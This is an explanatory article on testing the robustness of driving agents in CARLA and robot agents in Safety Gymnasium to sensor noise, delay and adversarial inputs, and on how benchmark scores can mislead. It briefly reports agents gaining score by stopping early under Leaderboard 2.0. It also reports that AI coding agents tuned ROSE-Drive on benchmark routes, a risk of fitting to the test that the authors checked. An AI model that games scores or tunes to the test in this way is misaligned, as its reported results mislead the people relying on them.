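# Testing the robustness of driving and safe-reinforcement-learning agents in CARLA and Safety Gymnasium

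## What the two simulators are and what a robustness test does

CARLA and Safety Gymnasium are open-source simulators in which researchers train and test programs, called agents or policies, that control a machine. CARLA simulates city driving. Safety Gymnasium simulates small robots that must complete a task, such as reaching a marked spot on the floor, while avoiding hazards. In both simulators, an agent takes in observations (camera images, distance readings, speed) and puts out actions (steering, throttle, braking). A robustness test measures how much worse the agent behaves when its sensor data become noisy, late, misleading or wrong.

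### Origins

A team from Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona built CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, because most research groups lacked the budget and crew to test even one robotic car on the road. Some situations, such as a child running into the car's path, are also too dangerous to stage. The open racing simulators of the time had no pedestrians or junctions, and commercial games with realistic cities gave researchers very little control over the sensors. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulator as a layer over the game engine Unreal Engine 4. It comes with towns, vehicles and pedestrians that are free to use, and the user sets the weather and sensors.

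CARLA runs as a server, which simulates and renders the world, and a client, which sends the agent's commands to the server and receives the sensor readings. The experimenter's code runs on the client side, between the readings and the agent, so it is a convenient place to alter the readings.

CARLA now has two release lines. Release 0.10.0 moved the simulator to Unreal Engine 5.5 (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*), and the older Unreal Engine 4.26 line got its own upgrade nine months later (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). A CARLA score needs to be reported with its version number because the newer engine renders camera images differently, so an agent trained on one line may receive unfamiliar images on the other even without a perturbation.

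Safety Gymnasium descends from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019 out of concern that a robot learning by trial and error will try dangerous things. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym as a common benchmark for methods that learn under safety limits. In its cluttered rooms, a robot earns reward for doing its task and separately accumulates a cost for unsafe contacts. Safety Gym connected to its physics engine, MuJoCo, through a software link that its maintainers stopped updating after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), presents a version rebuilt at Peking University that uses MuJoCo directly. It also adds robots, tasks for several agents, tasks that a robot must solve from camera images alone, and a library of 16 learning algorithms to compare.

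The two simulators give agents quite different observations. A typical CARLA agent uses camera images, sometimes with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Many Safety Gymnasium agents get a short list of numbers: acceleration, rotation, speed, sometimes a compass bearing to the goal, and a simplified "pseudo-lidar" computed from the known positions of nearby objects.

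### How an agent learns and acts

Both simulators run in a loop. The simulator gives the agent an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the simulator advances the world by a fraction of a second. It then gives the agent the next observation, which depends on that action.

Researchers train an agent to act well in this loop in two main ways. In imitation learning, the agent copies recorded driving by a person or an expert program. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and shifts towards the actions that raised that number. Constrained reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI made Safety Gym, also keeps the expected cost under a limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that should get from A to B as fast as possible within traffic safety standards.

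An end-to-end driving agent uses one trained network to turn sensor readings into driving commands or a planned path. The older design, a modular pipeline, has separate stages for recognising the scene, planning a route and working the controls. In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared a modular pipeline with two end-to-end agents, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. On their hardest task, crossing a town with traffic and pedestrians, the modular pipeline reached its destination in 77% of runs in the training town, the imitation agent in 83%, and the reinforcement learner in 7%. The reinforcement learner had trained on 12 days of simulated driving, and the imitation agent on only 14 hours of recordings. The modular pipeline tended to work well or fail completely, depending on whether its recognition stage found the road. This matters for robustness testing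 because two agents with similar scores can fail in very different ways.

### Why the agent has to drive

An open-loop test plays recorded data to the agent and scores its outputs without acting on them. A closed-loop test lets the agent's actions change what it observes next. Open-loop tests take few resources and give the same result every time. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), several of them from the CARLA team, asked whether such tests could be used to judge a driving model without letting it drive. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery.

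The numbers bear this out, with one qualification. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, ran a set of agents both ways in CARLA. The agent whose predicted path lay closest to the recorded one, UniAD-Base, was off by 0.73 m on average and finished 9.54% of its routes successfully. DriveAdapter was off by 1.01 m and finished 30.71%. (DriveAdapter had also learned from the internal features of an expert program, so the two did not start level, but path error still put them in the wrong order.)

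Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than path error does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no reliable link between path error and CARLA's driving score across seven agents. They also examined NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that checks each four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Across eight agents, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with CARLA's driving score. That is a small sample, and the two rankings still differed in places. An especially cautious agent ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in CARLA, where slow driving lowers the score. A score like NAVSIM's seems good enough for choosing which agents to test in closed loop.

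An experiment outside CARLA, in simulators that rebuild real streets from driving recordings, shows most clearly how the gap opens up. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models whose plans for turns succeeded 86–95% of the time on NAVSIM. When the models drove the car themselves, they completed 9–68% of the turns, even under a more lenient rule. For one model, the results showed that errors led to further errors. When it started from positions the human driver had reached, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames inside a junction. When it started from positions it had driven itself into, the figure was 12%. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, depending on the model, but only when the car pointed to one particular side. Moving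 the car 5 cm sideways caused one run in 176 to fail.

In the same experiment, when the authors started the car a few degrees off on the approach road, the models corrected the error well before the junction. The effect of a perturbation may therefore not match how serious it looks in a single frame, and only a closed-loop test can show whether the model will correct it a second later or fail the whole turn.

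Closed-loop results have their own weaknesses because they depend on the controller that turns a plan into pedal and wheel movements, the simulator's physics, and random variation in the traffic, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

### What the standard tasks assume

The standard tasks in both simulators test an agent under roughly the conditions it trained for. CARLA's first experiments were stricter than much later work because they kept a second town and two kinds of weather out of training. On the hardest task, the imitation agent's success rate fell from 83% to 38% in the new town but only to 82% in the new weather. These experiments did not test camera faults.

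Later CARLA benchmarks typically reuse training scenarios at test time, according to *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026). It pairs routes that have the same location and traffic, but one route in each pair contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned agents, success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. Outside CARLA too, most benchmarks for driving planners draw test data from the same places and kinds of traffic as the training data. *Shift & Drift* (2026) warns that this can hide the fact that an agent has memorised a map.

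Safety Gym shuffles its room layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one path. But training and test layouts come from the same generator, and the sensors behave identically in both. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents in both simulators, makes the same observation about Safety Gymnasium and sets out to break the assumption that training and test conditions match.

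### What the experimenter changes

Because the standard task contains no sensor trouble, the experimenter adds it. The cleanest way to state the rule comes from Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*. Let $s_t$ be the true state of the world at step $t$. A function $D$ alters it before it reaches the agent, so the agent receives $\tilde{s}_t = D(s_t)$ and picks its action from that:

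$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $P$ describes how the world changes from one step to the next. The second formula uses the true state $s_t$, without the tilde, because fogging a camera does not move the lorry in front. The score also comes from what really happened in the simulated world, so an experimenter who adds noise to a robot's readings has to check that the code counting collisions still uses the clean readings. Gu and colleagues treat altered actions (a slipping actuator, say) and altered worlds (a heavier robot, stronger wind) as separate disturbances. Testing these is legitimate, but it does not measure robustness to altered observations.

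Five kinds of perturbation come up in the literature on these simulators.

| Kind | What changes | Driving example | Robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The quality of the sensor data, with no particular agent in mind | Glare washes out part of the front camera image | Random noise shifts every distance reading |
| Distraction | Meaningful-looking content that has no bearing on the task | A construction cone stands in the next lane | A harmless object in a new colour enters the robot's camera view |
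| Timing fault | When the observation arrives | The agent steers by a camera frame half a second old | The readings freeze for several steps |
| State-estimate error | The agent's figure for its own position, heading or speed | The position reading puts the car half a metre to the left of where it is | The compass bearing to the goal is ten degrees off |
| Adversarial perturbation | The observation, by an amount computed to make this agent, or agents like it, fail | Tiny pixel changes, calculated from the driving network, steer the car towards the kerb | Small calculated shifts in the readings lead the robot into a penalised area |

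Gerstenecker and colleagues put the cone in the simulated street, so strictly they altered the scene, not the sensor data. This is still a robustness test because the car should drive on either way. If the cone stood in the car's own lane, the agent would have to respond to it, and the test would be one of skill. Safety Gym's easier Goal task has a similar object, a single vase that the robot can hit without penalty. But agents train with that vase present, so a test of distraction needs an object that was absent from training.

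Timing faults can delay the images a driving agent receives or the commands it sends. Both delays do similar damage, because the resulting action responds to a scene that has already changed. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that needs about 110 milliseconds per decision on a CARLA benchmark that calls for one every 100 milliseconds. They deliberately delayed its commands to check the effect.

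With a state-estimate error, the car points where it should, but the agent's heading value disagrees with its camera. This is easy to confuse with the junction experiment, where the car itself was turned 4 degrees off and its cameras showed it.

Corruption and adversarial perturbation may be the same size and differ only in how the experimenter picks them. Random noise comes from a fixed distribution, so testing with it estimates how an agent performs in ordinary bad conditions. An adversary searches a permitted range around the true reading for the value that does the most harm. This test shows only the worst case the search found, so a weak search makes an agent seem more robust than it is.

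### The order of a test

1. Choose the task, the agents and the score, and stop all further training. In CARLA the usual score is the driving score, the share of the route completed reduced by penalties for infractions; in Safety Gymnasium it is reward read together with cost.

2. Run every agent without any perturbation to get its clean score. An agent that barely drives has little left to lose: TCP, an older camera-based agent, lost only 0.8% of its driving score on the changed routes of *Fail2Drive*, from a clean score of 24.7 out of 100.

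3. Add one perturbation at a time, at several strengths, on the same routes or layouts as the clean runs. Keeping the rest of the scene fixed is what lets the experimenter put the drop down to the perturbation.

4. Compare the agents, looking at the size of the drop and at the level where each one ends up. The clean ranking may not survive. PlanT 2.0, which reads object positions straight from the simulator, led the learned agents on the ordinary *Fail2Drive* routes and fell behind a camera-and-LiDAR agent on the changed ones.

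5. Check the result on real sensor data and, where possible, on a physical machine. Gerstenecker and colleagues expressly do not argue that their simulated results carry over directly to real roads. Some faults also have a size that only hardware reveals. When vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla in *DrivingBench* (2026), the car under the quickest of them, Astra, had travelled a median of about 4 m between the capture of the last image the model had received and the moment its command took effect. A simulator that pauses the world while the agent computes would have put that distance at zero.

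## Choosing a CARLA test and reading its score

Researchers test agents in CARLA on several sets of routes with different rules, and the same agent can score 84 out of 100 on one set and 4 on another. The routes and the scoring rule also determine which effects of a perturbation a test can detect.

### The sets of routes

The CARLA team maintains a public ranking, the CARLA Leaderboard, which has had versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1. In all three, the agent gets a sparse list of points along the route, with commands such as "turn left at the intersection", and has to work out the rest from its sensors. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* allows the agent up to four cameras, one LiDAR and two radars. Version 2.0 doubles these limits. Both versions also allow a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer, and agents on a separate track get a detailed map as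 well. CARLA keeps version 1.0 available for comparison with older results, which is now its main use.

Version 2.0 includes difficult traffic situations, called scenarios, such as a parked car opening its door into the lane or an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Because the official scoring server is inactive, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) used the leaderboard's validation routes instead. These are 20 routes of about 12.5 km each in Town 13, where the agents had not trained. TransFuser++, an open-source agent that uses a camera and LiDAR, had a driving score of 4.4, covered 39% of the distance and had 1.65 collisions per kilometre. The Town 13 routes are suitable for testing long drives in an unfamiliar place. But a driving score of 4.4 has almost no room to fall, so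 distance driven and collisions per kilometre are more informative there.

For Bench2Drive, now the most common choice, Jia and colleagues made 220 routes, each about 150 m long and containing one scenario. Each of the 44 scenario types, 39 of them from Leaderboard 2.0, has five routes in different towns and weather. The benchmark runs on CARLA 0.9.15. Jia and colleagues chose short routes because scores on long ones vary so much. For example, a car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two.

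Bench2Drive's training data come from six cameras around the car, a LiDAR and five radars, but agents differ in how many of these they use. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) lists one camera for SimLingo, one camera and a LiDAR for TransFuser++, and six cameras for the paper's own agent, BevAD. Glare on the front camera therefore affects all of SimLingo's camera input but only one of BevAD's six images. Bench2Drive also compresses the camera images heavily, both in the training data and while the agent drives. Compression changes any noise added before it, so a test report should state whether the noise was added before or after compression.

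Bench2Drive is especially useful for robustness work because it shows which kinds of driving get worse. It sorts the scenarios into five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Some groups are small. Giving way has only two scenario types, or ten routes in total, so a single route changes its success rate by ten percentage points.

Jia and colleagues needed two days on eight H800 graphics processors to run the agent VAD over all 220 routes. At that rate, five kinds of perturbation at five strengths, plus a clean run, would take 52 days on the same processors. Jia and colleagues recommend a ten-route subset, Dev10, for development work, so that researchers do not tune their agents to the full set. It also makes sense to use Dev10 to choose which perturbation strengths to test on all 220 routes.

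Longest6 lies between these extremes. Its 36 routes are far longer than Bench2Drive's. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two strong agents on it. AutoMoT scored 25 and SimLingo scored 22, and each completed 70% of the distance. These scores are still high enough for a drop to show, and errors have time to build up on the longer routes, so Longest6 makes a good second test beside Bench2Drive.

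Scores from different versions of a benchmark are not comparable. Bench2Drive v0.0.4 keeps the 44 scenario types of v0.0.3 but has a new set of routes. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, AutoMoT led SimLingo and TransFuser++ on v0.0.3 with 89.68 but came last of the three on v0.0.4 with 84.32. Version 0.0.4 also has new training data, and Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2DriveZoo V0.0.4* supplies models trained on it, so a tester has to check that the model and the routes are from the same version.

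The scoring also changed in August 2024, when Jia and colleagues removed the penalty for driving too slowly and doubled the step limit for each run. They also fixed a bug that had given two agents, UniAD and VAD, the wrong rear-camera calibration data, in effect an unplanned perturbation. UniAD-Base's published success rate rose from the 9.54% quoted earlier to 16.36%, and DriveAdapter's from 30.71% to 33.08%.

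### From infractions to a score

For route $i$, let $R_i$ be the route completion, the percentage of the route's length that the car drives. Let $p_j$ be the penalty factor for infraction type $j$, and $n_{ij}$ the number of times the car commits it. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the factors to get the infraction penalty $P_i$, and averages the result over all $N$ routes to get the driving score:

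$$P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{driving score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i.$$

Bench2Drive adds the success rate, the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in time without a single infraction:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N}.$$

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the factors with coefficients $c_j$, which it adds up instead of multiplying:

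$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\, n_{ij}}.$$

| Infraction | Factor $p_j$ in version 2.0 | Coefficient $c_j$ in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Taking over four minutes to get through a blocking scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 |
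| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst |

Lower factors mean heavier penalties in version 2.0, but version 2.1 uses coefficients, which are higher for heavier penalties. Version 1.0 has the same factors as 2.0 but no penalties for emergency vehicles, blocking scenarios or slow driving. Bench2Drive uses the 2.0 factors without the slow-driving penalty. Distance driven off the road earns no credit in any of them.

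A run ends if the car strays more than 30 m from the route, is blocked for 180 simulated seconds, or runs out of time. None of these events has a penalty factor, so the car keeps the score it has earned up to that point.

Under the 2.0 rules, a car that finishes a route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores $100 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 42$. A car that drives half of the same route perfectly, then freezes until the simulator ends its run three minutes later, scores 50. The 2.1 rules raise the first car's score to $100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 47.6$, which is still lower than the frozen car's.

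Version 2.1 does fix a related problem on long routes. Koran and colleagues explain that under version 2.0, agents often gained by stopping early, before they incurred more penalties. For example, if a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 12.5 km route, version 2.0 multiplies the penalties, so the car's score peaks at about 5.8 after 2 km and falls to 0.2 by the end. Under version 2.1, the same car scores 6.7 after 2 km and 10.3 at the end. As long as infractions come at a steady rate, driving further always raises the 2.1 score.

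A driving score cannot be calculated from average completion and average penalty alone. On Town 13, TransFuser++ had an average completion of 39.29 and an average penalty of 0.182, which multiply to 7.2, but its driving score was 4.4. The score is lower because the car generally committed more infractions on the routes where it got furthest. A tester should therefore save the result of every route.

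### When the perturbed car stops

Suppose fog on the camera makes the car that scored 42 stop for good halfway along the route. Its score rises to 50, as if fog had improved its driving. Across a whole benchmark, scores will rise in this way on some routes and fall on others, so the average can hide a large change in behaviour.

Slowing down raises a similar problem. Leaderboard 2.0 compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at every quarter of the route and lowers the score if the car crawls. Bench2Drive doesn't penalize a crawling car unless it runs out of time. It reports speed separately as an efficiency figure, checked at every 5% of the route, but the average leaves out any route on which the car never reaches the first check, for example because a perturbation stops it at the start line.

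Success rate is less likely to mislead, since a car that freezes and a car that crashes both fail. But it is coarse, because once an agent fails a route on its clean run, a perturbation can't lower its score on that route, even if it makes the car hit a pedestrian instead of running a stop sign.

The two scores can also rank agents differently. Holtz and colleagues compared two planners that differed in how they produced a path and speed. One had a success rate of 59.4% and a driving score of 81.8, and the other had 57.4% and 82.6. The planner with more successes was less likely to break a rule to make progress, so it covered slightly less distance. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they are in the direction expected from the formula.

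A robustness test should report the driving score alongside success rate, route completion, infractions by type, and the number of runs that ended because the car stood still. If route completion falls but collisions do not rise, the agent is probably stopping. If collisions rise while route completion holds steady, the agent is driving on without seeing properly, which is usually more dangerous.

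### Faults in Bench2Drive's protocol

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found three faults in how Bench2Drive runs and scores agents, all of which can distort a robustness test.

The comfort metric has the most obvious fault. It splits a run into one-second segments and counts those in which acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and turning stay within limits taken from human driving. A car that stands still passes every segment. Jia and colleagues intended this for blocked cars, reasoning that standing still is safe for the passenger. But the code also contained errors, such as comparing degrees with limits in radians, that made nearly every segment with a moving car fail. Across eight agents, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time the car stood still. VAD stood still 48% of the time and got the best comfort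 score.

Correcting the code lowered the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then scored comfort by distance driven instead of time, and it fell to 0.06. They designed the new metric to break the link with standing still, so the 0.06 confirms that the fix worked but isn't separate evidence that the metric measures comfort well. With the old metric, a perturbation that makes cars freeze will appear to give passengers a smoother ride. Anyone who saved the car's position and motion for every frame can recompute the score without rerunning the simulator.

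The default controller, which turns an agent's planned path into steering, matters more for the driving score. It calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 m along the agent's path and another towards a target point on the route. It uses the route angle if that angle is smaller or if the car is tracking its path badly. In some scenarios, it overrode the agent in more than half of the frames.

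Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off and reran two agents on Dev10. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its success rate from 30% to zero. VAD's driving score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. Dev10 has only ten routes, but a fall as large as UniAD's is hard to attribute to chance. In a robustness test, the controller could hide much of the harm caused by noise. If noise makes the agent plan a sudden swerve, the planned angle is large, and the controller replaces it with the gentler route angle. Of the eight agents in the study, only UniAD and VAD use this controller. A tester can check another agent's code to see whether it does the same.

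The third fault is in the target points, which also tell the agent where to go. In the training data, the target lay about 5 m ahead of the car. During evaluation, the typical distance was 65 m for UniAD and 17 m for VAD, and in 13.7% of frames UniAD's target lay behind the car. The driving command comes from the same point on the route, so the agent could get "turn right" too early and "go straight" in the middle of the turn. So UniAD's supposedly clean runs already contained a perturbation. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues moved the targets closer, with the controller fix still in place, UniAD's score rose to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. They did not check whether the other six agents have the same mismatch.

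With both fixes, VAD scored 46.18 and UniAD 37.58 across all 220 routes. Jia and colleagues had published the opposite order, with UniAD-Base at 45.81 and VAD at 42.35. The fixes may not explain the whole reversal, because the two teams ran the agents separately.

The same study includes a baseline that every tester could copy, a program that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target point. On Dev10 it scored 48.57, less than five points below UniAD and VAD under the default protocol. Camera noise cannot lower that score, so the program would count as perfectly robust if robustness were judged only by the drop in score. If a perturbation lowers another agent's score to about this level, that agent is getting little out of its sensors.

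### What a near-perfect clean score says

Clean scores on Bench2Drive have risen fast. DriveAdapter had the highest score in the original paper, 64.22. The top entry on a public Bench2Drive score list hosted by Hugging Face, AlignDrive, has 89.07. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 97.71, with a success rate of 92.73%. Their score is slightly above the 97.02 of PDM-Lite, an expert program that reads the true state of the world from the simulator.

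The system behind this result, ROSE-Drive, adds hand-off rules, ready-made driving skills, a safety filter and a small vision-language model that proposes what to do next to an existing agent (here AutoMoT). AI coding agents improved these parts between versions using records of earlier runs, some of them on the benchmark's own routes, so the score could partly reflect fitting to the test. To check for this, Huang and colleagues ran a version developed only on v0.0.3 on the new v0.0.4 routes, where it scored 95.1 and AutoMoT alone scored 84.3. The final system scored 98.43 on v0.0.4 routes that they kept out of development. The system's performance therefore carries over to new routes with the same kinds of scenario, but much less well to long drives. On Longest6 it scored 52, about twice as much as AutoMoT alone but far below the maximum.

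A high clean score is a good starting point for a robustness test because the agent has few failures of its own to confuse the comparison. If its score falls from 97 to 80 under glare, the glare is very likely the cause. But the clean score does not predict how far the score will fall, because it does not measure how close the car came to failing. A car that stops 10 cm short of a pedestrian and one that stops 3 m short both get full marks, but a slightly late or blurred image could make only the first car hit the pedestrian. As more agents score near 100, clean scores will become less useful for telling which agents have a larger safety margin.

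Systems like ROSE-Drive also make it easier to run the test wrongly, because their sensor data go to several places. When Huang and colleagues added their system to SimLingo, the driving model still used only a camera, but a separate module used camera and LiDAR data to track other vehicles. If the experimenter adds noise only to the driving model's images, the safety filter still works from clean data and the whole system looks more robust than it is.

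### Short routes in familiar towns

Koran and colleagues argue that Bench2Drive's 150 m routes, each with one scenario, do not test whether an agent can plan and recover over a long drive. They also point out that agents have usually trained in the towns where Bench2Drive tests them, which is like running a driving service only in a district it has already mapped. TransFuser++ scored 84.21 on Bench2Drive and 4.4 on the Town 13 routes.

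Much of that gap comes from route length alone, so it doesn't prove that the agent drives far worse in a new town. At 1.65 collisions per kilometre, a car has about one collision in every four stretches of 150 m, so most short routes would have none. On Town 13, the car drove 4.9 km per route on average, enough for eight collisions at that rate. The two tests also used different penalty formulas. The comparison does show that an agent can score in the eighties on Bench2Drive while crashing very often.

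Robustness tests on short routes can end before some faults cause harm. A position estimate that drifts by a few centimetres each second may not matter over 150 m but may put the car in the wrong lane after two kilometres. A camera that freezes once every ten minutes will not freeze at all in most runs. Bench2Drive is much better suited to testing faults that act immediately, such as heavy noise or a blocked lens, and delays that last through the scenario.

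Holtz and colleagues suspect that some planners pick their actions by recognising landmarks from training. When they reduced the visual detail reaching their planner, its driving score rose from 66.86 to 82.62, although the error in its predicted path hardly changed (1.45 m against 1.43 m). If they are right, a test in a familiar town partly measures whether the agent can still recognise the place through the noise. Testing in a town the agent has never seen avoids this, but the tester has to check the training data first. For example, Town 13 was new to TransFuser++, but Bench2Drive's training set comes mostly from Towns 12 and 13.

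## Choosing a Safety Gymnasium task and reading reward against cost

Safety Gymnasium reports reward and cost as separate scores and, unlike CARLA, has no official formula for combining them. A robot can earn a high reward while exceeding the cost limit, or keep its cost at zero by standing still. The tester therefore has to choose a task in which both scores have room to rise or fall, and interpret them together.

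### The limit and its price

Researchers describe these tasks as constrained Markov decision processes. Ji and colleagues define one by seven items, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathbb{P}, R, \mathcal{C}, \mu, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\mathbb{P}$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $R$ gives the reward for that step. $\mathcal{C}$ lists the cost functions, each with its limit $b$. $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives later steps less weight. With a single cost, the aim is

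$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b,$$

$$J^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J^C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over starting states and over chance events during the episode. The limit applies only to this average, so a single episode can exceed it by any amount.

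Published scores usually leave out the discount. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, adds up the raw reward and cost of each episode and averages them over 128 episodes. Over a 1,000-step episode, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a raw cost of 1,000, but a discounted cost of about 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A test report should state whether its limit applies to the raw or the discounted sum.

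The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Lagrangian relaxation as often the most practical way to train under a limit. It turns the limit into a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big).$$

As the policy learns, the algorithm keeps adjusting the price, where $\hat{J}^C$ is the cost it has just measured and $\eta$ is a step size:

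$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}^C - b)\big).$$

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the Lagrange multiplier is 0.2, and its learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01. A shortcut through a hazard gains 2 points of reward and adds 6 to the cost. The penalty is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, so the shortcut still has a net gain of 0.8. If the robot's average cost is 55, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × (55 − 25) = 0.3, to 0.5. The penalty for the same shortcut is then 3 points, more than the reward it gains, and the policy learns to avoid it. The multiplier falls again once the average cost drops below 25.

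The price acts only during training, so if noise pushes the cost above the limit in a robustness test, nothing brings it back down.

The penalty weight also tends to overshoot. Ji and colleagues found that an agent trained this way swung between very safe and very unsafe behaviour more than one trained with a rival method. A PID controller, which adjusts the weight using the current excess, the accumulated excess and the trend, reduced the swings. The last version of an agent may be unusually good or bad, so it's worth saving and testing several.

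Setting a lower limit does not guarantee a safer agent either. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested a Lagrangian agent at limits of 15, 25 and 35 on the hardest level of FormulaOne, a camera-based racing task. The agent exceeded the lower limits by a wider margin.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

An environment's name gives the robot, the task and the level, so `SafetyCarGoal1-v0` is the Car robot on the Goal task at level 1.

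Point, the simplest robot, has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels and a free-rolling third, and steers by driving the two wheels differently. Racecar has a steered front axle, like a real car. Doggo and Ant walk on four legs, and Ant needs eight joint forces at every step. Wheeled robots are the better choice for a first test because noise may disrupt a legged robot's walking as well as its detection of hazards, and the score does not separate the two effects.

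There are six main tasks:

- In Goal, the robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears each time it arrives.
- In Push, it moves a box to the marked spot.
- In Button, it touches whichever of four buttons is lit.
- In Circle, it earns reward for moving along a circle, part of which lies out of bounds.
- In Run, it crosses to the far side of the map from a random starting direction.
- In Velocity, a walking or swimming robot moves as fast as it can below a speed threshold.

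The obstacles differ in whether they block the robot and when they add to its cost.

| Obstacle | How it behaves | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard zone | A flat area that the robot can drive through | Being inside it |
| Vase | A light object that moves when pushed | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A fixed cylinder | Touching it |
| Gremlin | A small object that moves by itself | Touching it |
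| Boundary wall (Circle only) | A line that the robot can cross | Being outside it |
| Wrong button (Button only) | A fixed button that is not lit | Pressing it |

According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal*, level 0 of the Goal task has no costs. Level 1 has eight hazard zones and one vase, which can be hit without adding to the cost. Level 2 has ten hazard zones and ten vases, and hitting a vase adds to the cost. Circle has two boundary walls at level 1 and four at level 2. In Velocity, each step above the speed threshold adds a cost of 1, so sensor noise there tests speed control rather than obstacle avoidance.

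### One Car Goal episode

At level 1, the simulator places the car, the goal, the hazard zones and the vase at random on a 3 m by 3 m floor. The car receives 72 numbers, which don't include a map or its position. Twenty-four come from its own sensors, which Safety-Gymnasium's *Car* lists as acceleration, speed, rotation, magnetic heading, and the position and spin of the rear wheel. The other 48 are "lidar" readings, 16 each for the goal, the hazard zones and the vase.

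Suppose the goal is 1.5 m straight ahead and the centre of a hazard zone is 0.6 m ahead on the same line. The agent sets the force on each driven wheel, and the car moves 2 cm per step. The simulator rewards the car for getting closer to the goal. With the weights in *engine.py*, the main file of the original Safety Gym code, the car earns 1 point per metre, or 0.02 for this step.

After 20 steps, the car is 0.2 m from the centre of the hazard zone, which is the zone's radius in the code of OmniSafe, a library of safe-reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each further step adds 1 to the cost until the car leaves on the other side. Crossing the 0.4 m zone takes 20 steps and adds 20 to the cost, most of the usual limit of 25. The car then reaches the edge of the goal, 0.3 m from the goal's centre. It has received 1.2 points of reward for the distance covered and gets 1 more for arriving. A new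 goal appears, the hazard zones stay where they are, and the episode continues until step 1,000.

Driving around the zone would have earned the same 2.2 points, because the distance reward depends only on where the car starts and finishes. But the detour would have taken longer and left less time for other goals, so avoiding cost on this task means giving up some reward.

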